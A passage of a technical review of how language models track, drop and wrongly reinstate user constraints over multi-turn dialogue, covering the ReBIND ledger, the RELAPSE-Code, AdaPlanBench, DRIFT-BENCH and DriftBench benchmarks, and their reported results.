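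The cancellation clearly influenced these replies, since the comments refer to it, but the functions stayed in the code. We therefore have to inspect the output to check whether a model has dropped a constraint, because asking the model isn't enough. An empty function is harmless in itself, but it makes a good test because a program can determine exactly whether it is there, and its presence doesn't affect whether the rest of the solution works.

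### Compiling the record into a new prompt

ReBIND's record, the contract ledger, has an entry for each constraint, with its text, a checker and a history of the checker's results. When the user withdraws a constraint, its entry becomes a tombstone. Before the model answers, the program compiles the ledger, which means that it leaves out the tombstones and lists the remaining constraints under the task in a numbered specification. If L is the ledger and K(L) is the compiled text, the reply is

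a = M(K(L))

with no history H in the input at all. The model receives neither the withdrawn request nor the message that withdrew it.

The table shows one of Zhu's scripts, translated from Chinese and shortened. Without ReBIND, the model receives every message in the left column. With ReBIND, it receives the task statement and the lines in the right column.

| Before: the user's messages, in order | After: the compiled specification |
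|---|---|
| Write `make_palindrome`, using only Python's standard library | 1. Implement `make_palindrome` and pass all tests. 2. Use only the standard library |
| Also define `audit_log` (it may be empty) | 3. Define `audit_log` |
| Also define `sanitize_args` | (nothing) |
| Also define `verify_bounds` | 4. Define `verify_bounds` |
| Also define `helper_check` | 5. Define `helper_check` |
| Also define `validate_input` | 6. Define `validate_input` |
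| State the time complexity in the docstring | (nothing) |
| `sanitize_args` is cancelled; keep the code lean | (nothing) |

ReBIND assembles its specification from stored entries instead of having a language model rewrite the transcript, as Liu and colleagues' mediator does, so a constraint marked as withdrawn with a tombstone can't reappear.

However, the specification also can't include a requirement that has no entry in the ledger. In the seventh row, the user asks for a note on time complexity (how the running time grows with the input) in the docstring, the description at the top of the function, but the compiled prompt omits this request. The omission doesn't affect the results because the benchmark treats the message as filler and doesn't score it. In real use, the requirement would be lost, because the original message is no longer in the model's input.

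After the model answers, the program runs the checkers on the code and adds the results to the histories. The tombstone for a withdrawn requirement keeps its checker, but a match now signals a possible relapse, meaning that the model is following the withdrawn requirement again. A match can also occur because a live constraint requires the same behaviour or because the code only mentions the function's name. ReBIND distinguishes these cases from relapses and blocks delivery only when the model has relapsed.

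To test this detector, a human rater classified 182 programs without seeing its verdicts. The two disagreed on four programs, and re-examination showed that the detector was right each time. The rater had overlooked a function nested inside another, next to a comment marking it as removed, so human readers can evidently miss a relapse too. The rule for settling these disagreements resembles the detector's own rule, which makes the audit less independent than it looks.

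### Adherence and incremental effect

A reply can satisfy a constraint without being influenced by it. If a user asks for the standard library only, a model solving a small exercise would probably have used nothing else anyway. Zhu therefore measures two quantities for each constraint c. Adherence is how often the reply y passes the checker q when the constraint is in the prompt:

A = P(q(y) = 1 | c in the prompt)

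Incremental effect is the part of adherence that depends on the constraint:

B = A − P(q(y) = 1 | placeholder in place of c)

If 98 of 100 replies use only the standard library when the user asks for it, and 96 of 100 do when the user doesn't, then A is 0.98 but B is only 0.02. A and B are almost equal for a request to define an empty function called `audit_log`, because a model would hardly ever write one unprompted.

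The placeholder is a neutral sentence of the same length as the constraint. Deleting the constraint instead would shorten the prompt and move everything after it, and either change could alter the output regardless of what the constraint meant.

Zhu checked the method on 60 administrative sentences unrelated to the code. In the half of the design where the checkers rarely passed, every estimated effect was zero. Where they usually passed, 95% of the estimates were within 0.2 of zero and the largest was 0.3, about what random variation would produce with ten samples. ReBIND treats anything within 0.2 of zero as no effect, so it can't distinguish a weak influence from none.

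The probe that measures these quantities needs an average of 21 replies to the same prompt for each diagnosis. Given one dialogue that later relapses and one that doesn't, it assigns the higher risk to the one that relapses about 90% of the time, even at a distance of eight turns (0.897, 95% interval 0.829 to 0.963). But probing uses about 15 times as many tokens as solving the task, while compiling adds only about 50% to the tokens used by the plain dialogue. Compiling every time would therefore use fewer tokens than first probing to see whether a dialogue needs it.

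### Relapse by constraint load

RELAPSE-Code, the benchmark for these experiments, has 67 tasks from HumanEval, a standard collection of short Python problems with tests. Its 201 checkers each accept a known correct solution and reject a deliberately faulty one. Every dialogue follows the pattern in the table above. The first message states the problem, the next m messages each request a helper function, and a later message cancels the second helper function by name. The number m is the constraint load. In the delayed version, one or more unrelated requests come before the cancellation.

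The scripts contain only user messages. The model reads them all and writes one program, so it has no earlier code of its own that defines the withdrawn function, and "relapse" is a loose term here. In an ordinary coding session, the function would already be in several earlier replies, like the bulleted reply in the shop owner's conversation, and relapse might well be more common.

Qwen3-8B, the main model, solved 82% of the problems when they had no extra constraints. The table shows the share of its programs that contained the withdrawn function when the model received the plain dialogue.

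| Helper functions requested | Immediate cancellation | Delayed cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.238 |
| 8 | 0.304 | 0.403 |

Relapse is rare with two helpers, but with eight and a delay, two programs in five contain the function that the user cancelled. The increase of 0.392 (95% interval 0.300 to 0.483) is far too large to be due to chance. It also appeared across the tasks, with relapse rising on 45 of them between the lightest and heaviest load and falling on one.

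Relapse may depend on how similar the constraints are, as well as how many there are. At the heaviest load, seven nearly identical requests for helper functions remain in force, so the model has to produce a long uniform list with one item missing. A user who set eight unrelated rules and cancelled one might see much less relapse. Zhu's design can't separate these two effects.

Zhu also varied the number of turns between the cancellation and the final answer. The relapse rate was 0.233 when the model answered immediately after the cancellation, and it hardly changed with gaps of up to eight turns (−0.017, 95% interval −0.075 to 0.036). In SEQUOR, however, models followed live constraints less as the conversation went on. A reminder every ten turns would therefore come too late for a withdrawn constraint, because the model can relapse in the next reply.

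With the compiled specification, Zhu found no relapse in 2,968 programs. This was nearly inevitable because the model never receives the withdrawn name and is unlikely to invent a function called `sanitize_args`. The result does confirm that compilation removed the right entries and that nothing else in the prompt suggested them.

### Stronger models

Two stronger models served as controls. Given the plain dialogue, Qwen3-Max produced no relapses in 600 programs and Kimi-K2.7-Code produced none in 594. Each model's true relapse rate is therefore below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, because an event that doesn't occur in n trials has a true rate below about 3/n at that confidence level. ReBIND had no relapses to repair in these models on these scripts, so its measured benefit comes from one small model.

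Compiling made Kimi's results worse. In the first round of tests, the model used up its output limit on reasoning and returned no code in 13% to 29% of runs with the plain dialogue and 51% to 94% with the compiled specification. In a pilot, a higher limit cut these failures to 2% and 20% respectively. Zhu judged the compiled results unusable and completed the new round with the plain dialogue only.

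Cancellations also did little harm on average in tests on real software projects. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took five changes from public projects and, for each, used several histories of requests that all ended in the same requirements. It tested 14 combinations of model and agent program, including Kimi-K2.7-Code and the newer Qwen3.7-Max. Average success was 78.8% when the user stated the requirements directly and 80.3% when the history also contained a temporary requirement that the user cancelled.

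Some individual runs changed in ways the average doesn't show. Of 100 matched sets in which the agent succeeded with the direct statement, it failed in 13 with the cancellation. But it failed in 19 when the history merely repeated the same requirements, so ordinary variation between runs could explain many of the 13. As in Zhu's scripts, the agent received the whole history before it wrote any code.

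Models do worse when they have to reply partway through a dialogue. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks revealed piece by piece. In some runs, the user proposed changing one requirement partway through. Average accuracy was 55.4% without a proposal, 49.9% when the user later accepted the change, and 47.4% when the user rejected it.

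Not all of that loss comes from confusion about which requirement applies. Two clarifying messages that changed nothing lowered accuracy to 51.0%. An accepted change lowered it only about one point more than this neutral conversation did, and a rejected change nearly four points more. Still, the wrong answers suggest some confusion. Among errors that appeared only after an accepted change, 31% of the final replies contained the replaced requirement. After a rejected change, 60% contained the rejected proposal.

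Chen and colleagues' coding tasks come closest to Zhu's. The user renames the function the model has to write, and a program that defines both names fails. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88% with or without the change, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 95% to 86%, and one other model fell from 99% to 44%, although neutral clarifications alone lowered its score to 68%. Zhu's clean results for Qwen3-Max and Kimi therefore don't show that every newer model handles replaced instructions reliably.

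The same study provides some independent evidence that compiling helps. The eight models averaged 90.9% when a single message stated the revised task directly, and 85.1% when it contained the original task, the proposed change and the user's acceptance. Removing the obsolete requirement gained almost six points, even in models much stronger than Qwen3-8B. The experimenters wrote the revised statements themselves, so this is the gain when the record is known to be correct.

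### Checking afterwards and compiling beforehand

Compiling is only one way to use a ledger. A system could also leave the conversation as it is, check the finished program for withdrawn functions, and ask for another attempt if it finds one. Zhu compared three methods on Qwen3-8B, running each one 402 times with a limit of 4,000 tokens and three attempts per run.

| Method | Relapse rate |
|---|---|
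| Retry with a checker that has no information about withdrawals | 0.250 |
| Retry with a report based on the ledger | 0.025 |
| Compiled specification | 0.000 |

The blind checker can reject a program that fails a test or lacks a required function, but it can't flag a function the user has cancelled. With the ledger, the report lists that function as a violation, and the model usually removes it.

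Zhu estimates the difference in relapse rate between blind retry and compiling at 0.192 (95% interval 0.134 to 0.251), not the 0.250 found by subtracting the overall rates. The estimate pairs runs of the same dialogue, so the two figures can differ if the overall rates cover different sets of runs. The detector flagged 82 of the 1,206 final programs, which fits 77 relapses with blind retry, 5 with ledger feedback and none with compiling. Since 77/402 is 0.192, the paired estimate appears to use all 402 blind-retry runs, while 0.250 would correspond to 77 relapses in about 308. The lower figure is therefore safer to quote.

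Most of the benefit came from knowing which constraints the user had withdrawn. Feedback after the fact removed 72 of the 77 relapses, and compiling removed the other five, a further gain of 0.012 (95% interval 0.0025 to 0.0224). Feedback may be the better choice for many applications, because it keeps the conversation in the input and so can't lose a request like the one about the docstring. But it needs an exact test for each withdrawn constraint, and some constraints, such as a request about tone, don't have one.

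### One-sentence notes

Zhu also tested whether a short note could replace the full method. Qwen3-8B received the plain dialogue plus a note of one or two sentences, and had a single attempt. The tombstone note reminds the model that the user has revoked the request for the named function and tells it to follow the latest requirements. The positive-replacement note states that the function is no longer needed and tells the model to keep the code lean and define only the helpers still required. A third note of nearly the same length serves as a placebo and concerns the numbering of project documents.

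| Input | Relapse rate |
|---|---|
| Plain dialogue | 0.135 |
| With the placebo note | 0.140 |
| With the tombstone note | 0.087 |
| With the positive-replacement note | 0.047 |
| Compiled specification | 0.000 |

The tombstone note prevented about a third of the relapses, and the positive replacement prevented about two-thirds. Neither measurably lowered the score for the rest of the program. The placebo had no effect, so the content of the tombstone note seems to matter. The placebo was a useful control because even irrelevant reminders helped a little in Ding and colleagues' experiments.

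The evidence for the tombstone note is moderate. Its advantage over the plain dialogue was 0.048, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.085. Zhu made two main comparisons with this note and adjusted the p-values, since each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. The adjusted p-value for the comparison with the plain dialogue was 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The advantage over the placebo was slightly larger, at 0.053, and the evidence for it was stronger.

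The more effective note is only loosely a "positive replacement", because it still mentions the withdrawn function and ends with a prohibition. It may work better because it gives the model a general rule for the code it is about to write, whereas the tombstone note only records what the user revoked. Both notes reduced relapse despite naming the withdrawn function. However, Varshney and Yadav later found that adding a "do not follow" list to every user message raised relapse to 0.380, compared with 0.148 for a list of live constraints alone.

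### What compiling costs

ReBIND used 1.49 times as many tokens per completed task as the plain dialogue, even though it shortens the conversation. The scripts are brief to begin with, and the total includes the model's output. In a conversation of 50 long turns, a compiled list could well use fewer tokens than the history it replaces, but Zhu did not test dialogues of that length.

In the single-attempt test, compiling also raised the share of replies whose code a program could not read, from 0.2% with the plain dialogue to 6.0% with the compiled specification. A separate check of 762 replies suggests that many such failures contain sensible code inside broken formatting. The overall score fell by 0.034 (95% interval 0.024 to 0.044), probably in large part because unreadable replies count as failures.

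Zhu leaves unreadable replies out of the relapse rates, which could make the compiled specification look better than it is. But even if every unreadable reply in the single-attempt test had contained the withdrawn function, compiling would still have reduced relapse by 0.075.

At light loads, compiling causes more failures than it prevents. With two helper functions, the plain dialogue relapsed in about 1% of runs, while compiling produced unreadable output in at least 6.7% of runs across the load experiment. With eight helpers, compiling prevented relapse in 30% to 40% of runs, with a similar rate of unreadable output. A developer could therefore send the plain dialogue by default and compile only after the user has withdrawn something from a long list.

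Zhu hoped to recover some of the losses with adaptive repairs, which depend on what went wrong. If a reply missed a constraint, the program repeated that constraint in a final checklist. If the code was unreadable, the program began the next reply with the marker that opens a block of code. Zhu compared this with using the checklist for every failure and with returning a list of violations. All three methods used the compiled specification. The final pass rates were 89.3% for adaptive repair, 90.0% for the fixed checklist and 91.0% for the list of violations.

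Adaptive repair did 1.7 points worse than the simplest method, but the interval runs from 5.0 points worse to 1.2 points better, so there is no detectable difference. A gain of more than about one point is unlikely. Nine in ten programs already passed with the simple list, which left little to repair. Choosing the repair to suit the failure might still help on harder tasks.

### Edits known in advance

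In RELAPSE-Code, the scripts supply the edits, so ReBIND doesn't have to work out what the user wants. Each request for a helper comes from a template, and the cancellation names the function it removes. Two people confirmed that all 201 constraints had the right checkers, but Zhu points out that perfect agreement on template sentences is weak evidence that the mapping would work elsewhere. The zero relapse rate therefore shows what a correct record can do, but it doesn't show how often a system could build one from free conversation.

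Real cancellations are seldom as explicit as that. The shop owner's "the bullets can go" is only slightly less explicit, but "Actually, make it simpler" might cancel three earlier constraints or none. An extractor would have to choose which entries become tombstones, and in ReBIND a wrong choice could remove a live constraint from the input entirely. The model would also need the earlier lamp description to describe "the matching floor lamp" as the shop owner requests, but the ledger would have no entry for that description because it is not a constraint.

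The benchmark is also a weak test of forgetting. Qwen3-8B obeyed live constraints 98.3% of the time with the plain dialogue, partly because defining an empty function is easy. Compiling could hardly improve on that, so these results can't show whether it would help with the fading that SEQUOR measured. They also cover only one programming language, scripts in Chinese and distances of at most eight turns.

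Wu and colleagues propose a similar ledger for coding agents that records each requirement's identity, scope and status. They describe it as an untested hypothesis and suggest comparing it with an ordinary summary of the same length, under the same budget, to see whether it prevents failures without lowering success on directly stated tasks. Zhu's experiments don't include such a summary, so any short, up-to-date restatement of the task might provide some of the benefit of compiling.

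## Supplying a complete constraint list in planning and logic tasks

In Zhu's scripts, meeting one constraint never made another harder to meet, since a program can define five empty functions as easily as one. In planning, each new constraint rules out some of the plans that would satisfy the others. A model could receive a perfect record of the constraints, try to obey them all, and still fail because it can't find an answer that satisfies every one. Two studies from 2026 come close to testing this by giving the model all the constraints disclosed so far at each turn.

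### AdaPlanBench: household plans with hidden constraints

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives models 307 household problems, such as opening a tight jar or getting the wrinkles out of a suit. (A different team built the mediator.) Each problem has a hidden list of world constraints, which are missing tools ("there is no iron at home"), and a hidden list of user constraints, which are preferences, such as avoiding anything that generates high heat. At the middle difficulty, which the main results use, a problem has about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints.

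To write these lists, the team had three language models propose plans, added constraints against the tools those plans used, and asked for new plans without those tools. The constraints therefore block the solutions a model is likely to propose first. GPT-5.4 then removed any constraint that would rule out a known reference solution, so each problem should still be solvable.

The model first proposes a plan without seeing either list. GPT-5.4 checks the plan against both, and a simulated user names the constraints it broke. If the plan needs missing tools, the user mentions only those and leaves preferences for a later turn. The model then revises the plan. The run ends when a plan breaks no constraints, or when the model breaks no new ones for two turns in a row, which means it is repeating known mistakes.

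To succeed, the final plan must break no constraints and average at least 4 on each quality rated by three judge models. The models use a scale from 1 to 5 and rate qualities such as physical plausibility and whether the plan would accomplish the task. The table gives the results without any added record.

| Model | Final plan breaks no constraint (%) | Final plan also passes on quality (%) | Repeat violations per problem |
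|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6 | 67.8 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 85.3 | 61.9 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 90.2 | 43.3 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 67.8 | 42.4 | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 77.0 | 35.5 | 1.36 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 91.2 | 34.5 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.7 | 29.3 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.1 | 17.9 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.6 | 17.3 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4 | 14.4 | 0.86 |
| Average | 82.1 | 36.4 | 0.80 |

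On average, 36% of runs succeeded, 18% ended with a broken constraint, and 46% ended with a plan that obeyed every constraint but wasn't good enough. Reminding the model of the constraints therefore could not directly fix more than 70% of the failures. In one of these, the user asked how to repair a table lamp with damaged wiring, and GPT-5 proposed tying a plastic bag over the plug, writing a warning on it and storing the lamp in a box. In another, Gemini-3.1-Pro proposed clearing a blocked toilet by flushing ice cubes down it to ram the blockage, but ice floats.

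The size of this group depends on the team's pass mark. Lowering it from 4 to 3 would raise Gemini-3.1-Pro's success rate to 69%, twice the figure in the table.

### What the constraint block changed

In the constraint-tracking condition, a program collects every constraint disclosed so far and adds the list to the model's input at each turn. If D is the set of disclosed constraints and K(D) is that set written out as text, the reply is

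a = M(H ⊕ u ⊕ K(D))

The program deletes the block from earlier turns, so the input contains only one up-to-date copy and avoids the growth that makes the snowball use so many tokens. H still contains the messages in which the user first stated each constraint. The paper's formula puts the block last, as here, but its text says in one place that the block is appended and in another that it is prepended.

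The program has an exact record of what the user has disclosed, and the user never withdraws anything, so the block is in effect an oracle list of the constraints disclosed so far. It can't include constraints the user hasn't yet disclosed, which the model still has to discover by proposing plans.

Liu and colleagues tried the block on four models. The share of runs that ended with no broken constraints typically rose by 5% to 15%, but the success rate rose by less than 3% for three of the four models. They conclude that an explicit record helps models respect known constraints but does little to help them succeed at the task.

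The small gain in success is roughly what a useful reminder should produce here. Only 17% of Qwen3-8B's constraint-obeying plans passed on quality (14.4 out of 82.4). If the block gave that model 15 more constraint-obeying plans per hundred problems, and these passed at the same rate, its success rate would rise by 2.6 points. The block also had less to add in this comparison, because the simulated user already repeated any constraint that the model broke a second time. The block therefore seems to have achieved much of what a record of constraints can, but broken constraints were the smaller part of the problem in this task.

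In a related experiment, efforts to improve a plan's quality interfered with keeping to the constraints. When a model had found a plan that broke no constraints but was of poor quality, the team told it which qualities were lacking and allowed up to six more revisions. Success improved by around 10%, but the share of plans that broke no constraint fell by roughly 40% for two open models and 20% for two commercial ones. The models improved their plans partly by returning to things the user had ruled out. Liu and colleagues suspect that models attend to the newest criticism at the expense of older constraints. They report no run that combined this feedback with the constraint block, which might have prevented some of the violations.

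User constraints caused more trouble than world constraints, both in repeat violations and when the team tested each list alone. A user constraint can rule out more options at once. A missing hammer removes only one tool, but if the user doesn't want to strike the jar, the mallet and the back of a spoon are ruled out too. The strongest models also ran into more new constraints per turn than the weak ones, perhaps because they switched to a different method after a rejection instead of adjusting the old one.

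### Contradiction and satisfiable drift

A language model has to judge household plans, which makes it hard to tell exactly what went wrong. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) uses puzzles that a program can check. Its benchmark, DRIFT-BENCH, has 816 test problems of three types: matching four people with colours, pets and professions; assigning five to seven events to time slots; and seating six to eight people around a table. Over four to ten turns, the user adds one to three constraints at a time, reaching about a dozen, and the model has to return a complete solution each time. A different benchmark, DriftBench, tests whether models break constraints that they can restate correctly.

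When the puzzles were generated, a solver (a program that determines whether a set of formal constraints can all hold at once) confirmed that each one has a solution at every turn. During the tests, it also checks a ledger of constraints. After each reply, a language model extracts the new constraints from the latest exchange in a formal notation, and the program adds them to the ledger. Unlike AdaPlanBench's block, the ledger can contain mistakes.

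If L is the ledger, A is the model's answer and SAT(S) means that everything in S can hold together, the two main failures are:

- contradiction: SAT(L) is false, so no answer could satisfy the ledger
- satisfiable drift: SAT(L) is true, but SAT(L ∪ A) is false, so a valid answer exists and the model gave a different one

An invented example shows both. A user wants to schedule a demo, a review and an interview, which can share a day, on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. The demo must be on an earlier day than the review (C1), the review must be on Wednesday (C2), and the interview can't be on the same day as the demo (C3).

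| Ledger | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C1, C2, C3 as the user stated them | Demo Monday, interview Tuesday, review Wednesday | Correct |
| C1, C2, C3 as the user stated them | Demo Monday, interview Monday, review Wednesday | Satisfiable drift, because the answer breaks C3 |
| C1 recorded backwards (review before demo), C2, C3 | Any | Contradiction, because no day is left for a demo after Wednesday |

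In the last row, the solver can report which constraints conflict as well as that the ledger is impossible. *Counting Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (Bendik and Meel, 2021) defines a minimal unsatisfiable subset as a set of constraints that can't all hold, but could if any one of them were removed. Here it consists of the reversed C1 and C2. The full ledger isn't minimal, because it is still impossible without C3. The subset narrows the search for the mistake from three entries to two, but it can't show which of the two is wrong.

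A system that checks only whether its record is consistent would catch the contradiction in the last row but miss the drift in the middle row. To catch drift, it must also check the answer against the record.

### How often each failure occurred

Kawada compared four methods. In the direct method the model answers without reasoning first, and in the chain-of-thought method it reasons briefly before answering. The ledger method adds the ledger to the input. MUS-Repair also adds the ledger, then uses the solver to check the ledger and the answer, and allows up to two retries. If the ledger is contradictory, the retry message includes a minimal unsatisfiable subset. The table shows the percentage of turns answered correctly, judged against the user's actual requirements, and the failures that remained after MUS-Repair.

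| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Ledger | MUS-Repair | Drift left | Contradictions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 27.9 | 25.2 | 30.0 | 3,970 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 38.2 | 3,438 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 68.7 | 1,774 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 62.7 | 2,115 | 2 |

Adding the ledger without checking the answer helped two models and hurt two, and the changes nearly cancelled out. Kawada suggests that a ledger of up to 3,000 tokens takes up room that a small model needs for reasoning, while the largest model already tracks the constraints well enough without it. The ledger seems to help late in a dialogue. Qwen3-32B's accuracy at turn ten was 6.5% of its first-turn accuracy with the direct method and 23.6% with the ledger. This ratio also rose for the other three models, but by less. The ledger helps little in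 the early turns, when the constraints are few and recent.

After MUS-Repair, between 98% and 100% of the remaining errors were drift. Kawada presents this as the central finding and also writes that contradiction drops to near zero after repair, but contradictions were rare to begin with. The solver found them in one turn for Qwen3-8B, in 87 of 5,672 turns for Qwen3-32B, and in hardly any for the other models. Repair made only 17% of the ledgers in those 87 turns consistent. This may be because a retry replaces only the entries extracted in the current turn. If the ledger recorded C1 backwards on Monday's message and the clash with C2 appeared a turn later, no retry could remove the wrong entry.

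The minimal unsatisfiable subsets therefore can't have contributed much to the gains, even though the method is named after them. On gpt-oss-20b, which improved by 15 points over the ledger alone, the solver flagged a contradictory ledger only twice. The improvement came from checking the answers and asking for another attempt. The next table shows how often the final answer was correct after a check found each type of problem.

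| Problem found | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer conflicts with the ledger | 4.0% of 4,131 turns | 5.5% of 3,643 | 33.3% of 2,402 | 21.2% of 2,471 |
| Answer omits a person or event | 65.5% of 139 | 69.8% of 275 | 33.3% of 735 | 26.7% of 30 |
| Answer is unreadable | (none) | (none) | 23.4% of 449 | 18.5% of 416 |

The Qwen models could usually fill in a missing entry but almost never recovered from a conflict with the ledger. For gpt-oss-20b, the 33.3% amounts to about 800 turns, or 14 points of accuracy, which is nearly all of its gain. Zhu tested retries without feedback, using the blind checker, but Kawada didn't, so some of that gain may come from having more attempts.

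When an answer conflicts with the ledger, the retry message mentions the conflict but not which constraint the answer breaks. Kawada proposes listing the broken constraints in future versions. This would make the message more like Zhu's ledger report, which named the cancelled function and removed most relapses. The improvement would probably be smaller here, because deleting a function leaves the rest of a program unchanged, while moving one guest at a table gives two or more people new neighbours.

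The drift counts probably include some other errors. If the extractor misses a constraint, the model can give an answer that matches the ledger but violates the user's request. The published breakdown contains no such case among more than 11,000 errors. That would require almost perfect extraction. For gpt-oss-20b, only about 1,600 wrong answers came in turns where the check found a conflict, fewer than the 1,774 that Kawada counts as drift. Some of the difference may be extraction errors, but drift would still be by far the most common failure.

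### Remembering constraints and satisfying them together

Kawada attributes drift to models forgetting their earlier commitments. Accuracy does fall steeply as a dialogue goes on, even with MUS-Repair, from 93% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth for gpt-oss-120b. In one published dialogue, the user puts Karen in seat 3 in the first message, and three turns later Qwen3-8B, using the direct method, moves her to seat 4, which also looks like forgetting.

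But the number of constraints grows with the number of turns, so the puzzles also become harder. In the scheduling example, 27 timetables are possible before the user states any constraint. C1 leaves nine, C2 leaves six of those, and C3 leaves four. A model given all three constraints still has to find one of the four.

Other results fit this explanation better than forgetting. With MUS-Repair, gpt-oss-20b solved 86% of scheduling turns and 39% of seating turns. The two types of puzzle have similar numbers of turns, and the scheduling puzzles end with slightly more constraints, so if forgetting were the main cause, the scores should be closer together. Seating is harder because each person's place affects the neighbours on both sides. Qwen3-8B also got 28% of first turns wrong, when there were no earlier turns to forget. In the dialogue about Karen, the user asks at turn 2 that Charlie not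 sit next to Frank, and the model's immediate reply seats them side by side.

Kawada could have separated the two causes by giving the models each finished puzzle in a single message, as Laban and colleagues did with their shards, and comparing the scores with those for the last turn of the dialogue. The study reports no such test. If the scores matched, the dialogue itself would not be lowering accuracy, and no constraint record could raise it much.

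Models can also meet most constraints but fail to meet all of them together, as *DeepPlanning* (2026) found in travel planning, where the best model produced a fully correct plan in only 35.0% of cases. A single overspent budget or double booking made a plan incorrect. Formatting rules seldom compete the way travel constraints do. Using bullets, for example, doesn't make it harder to write in French. Varshney and Yadav's formatting tests with oracle records therefore come closer to measuring only whether models obey the constraints.

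Finding a violation is often much easier than correcting it. In *Constraint-aware Path Planning from Natural Language Instructions Using Large Language Models* (2026), most models struggled to produce valid routes through more than 15 to 20 cities. The checking module still detected the violations and could warn the user, but the models couldn't reliably fix them.

For puzzles and timetables, a developer can avoid this difficulty by using conventional software to search for the answer. The kind of solver that Kawada used to check answers can also produce them, so with a correct ledger it could have solved every puzzle in the benchmark, and the language model would only have had to extract the constraints. No such program exists for unblocking a toilet or writing a product description, so the model has to find the answer itself. A developer who sees repeated violations in such tasks could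 first try stating every current constraint in a new conversation. If the model still breaks them, a better record is unlikely to help.

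## Models that can restate a constraint and still break it: DriftBench

Kawada took broken constraints as a sign that models had forgotten them. A more direct test is to ask the model to state the constraints around the time it breaks them. Kruthof (2026) does this in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* with DriftBench, a benchmark in which a model develops a research proposal over six turns. The models could nearly always repeat the constraints, even when their proposals didn't fully follow them.

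### Research briefs under pressure

Each conversation starts from one of 38 research briefs in 24 fields, such as ecology and economics. A brief contains an objective, five to eight hard constraints (234 across all briefs) and three to five banned moves, which are tempting additions the model must not make. The objective of one brief is to find out whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts the peak of measles outbreaks. The model's proposal must exclude counties with fewer than 10,000 residents, and one banned move is using social-media sentiment to measure hesitancy. Unlike solutions to Kawada's puzzles, such proposals can't be checked by a solver.

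The system prompt tells the model to refuse any refinement that would violate a hard constraint, and to end every answer with a constraint checklist. Seven models worked on each brief under four conditions:

- single reply: the model writes the full proposal at once
- neutral: the user sends "Continue." four times, then asks for the final proposal
- pressure: the user instead asks for more novelty, a clearer mechanism, one more component and a tighter causal story, then for the final proposal
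- checkpoints: the user applies the same pressure, but the model also has to reflect on the brief after the second and fourth turns

Kruthof ran each combination twice. Without the failed runs and 30 leftover pilot runs, 2,116 remain.

### The knows-but-violates rate

After each of the first five turns, the program copies the conversation and asks the model, in the copy, to reproduce the objective, hard constraints and banned moves word for word. This restatement probe never enters the original conversation, so it can't act as a reminder.

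A judge model scores the final proposal's adherence from 0 to 4. A score of 4 means that the proposal fully and explicitly respects every hard constraint. A score of 3 means that it breaks none but stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and lower scores mean at least one clear violation. If r is the accuracy of the last restatement and s is the adherence score, then

knows-but-violates rate = share of pressure runs with r ≥ 0.8 and s < 4

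The name is stronger than the definition, because a run with a score of 3 counts although the judge found no clear violation.

Restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, and every one that didn't hit the output limit passed the 80% mark. Gemini 3.1 Pro's restatements often hit the limit, but its accuracy was 100% when Kruthof raised it. The table shows the knows-but-violates rate, in per cent, under two judges.

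| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 | 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4 | 96.1 |

(Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate under Opus rises to 25.0% if its truncated restatements count as correct.)

GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals 0.535 points lower on adherence than Opus did, on average. Across both judges, 84.5% of the scores for pressure runs were 3 or 4, on either side of the cut-off, so a half-point difference turns many passes into failures. But GPT-5.4 also scored single replies lower, so the difference between the judges largely cancels out when comparing conditions. Average adherence fell from 3.77 for single replies to 3.45 under pressure with Opus as the judge, and from 3.24 to 2.90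 with GPT-5.4.

The rates also need to be compared with scores for single replies, given before the user applied any pressure. As judge, GPT-5.4 gave these replies an average of 3.24 and scored only 3.6% of them below 3, which implies that about 70% scored below 4. With Opus as judge, that share is about 22%, and pressure raises it to about half. Most of the rate under GPT-5.4 is therefore due to strict judging rather than to what happened during the conversation.

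The judges' results also differ on which model is worst. The first version of the paper used GPT-5.4 as the judge for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus for the other models, and ranked Sonnet last at 99%. Kruthof has withdrawn that ranking.

### Stretched constraints and human raters

When Opus scored the proposals, 91.1% of the knows-but-violates cases received exactly 3. The share of proposals with a clear violation rose only from 0.6% to 4.3% under pressure, and Llama wrote 20 of the 23 such proposals. When GPT-5.4 did the scoring, the share rose more, from 3.6% to 26.6%.

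Four human raters, including Kruthof, labelled the constraints in 109 final proposals without knowing which model or condition each came from. They found a violation in 2 of 26 single replies and 15 of 41 pressure runs. They were also harsher than the model judges. Of 486 constraints that both the humans and a model judge checked one by one, the humans marked 27 as violated and the judge marked none.

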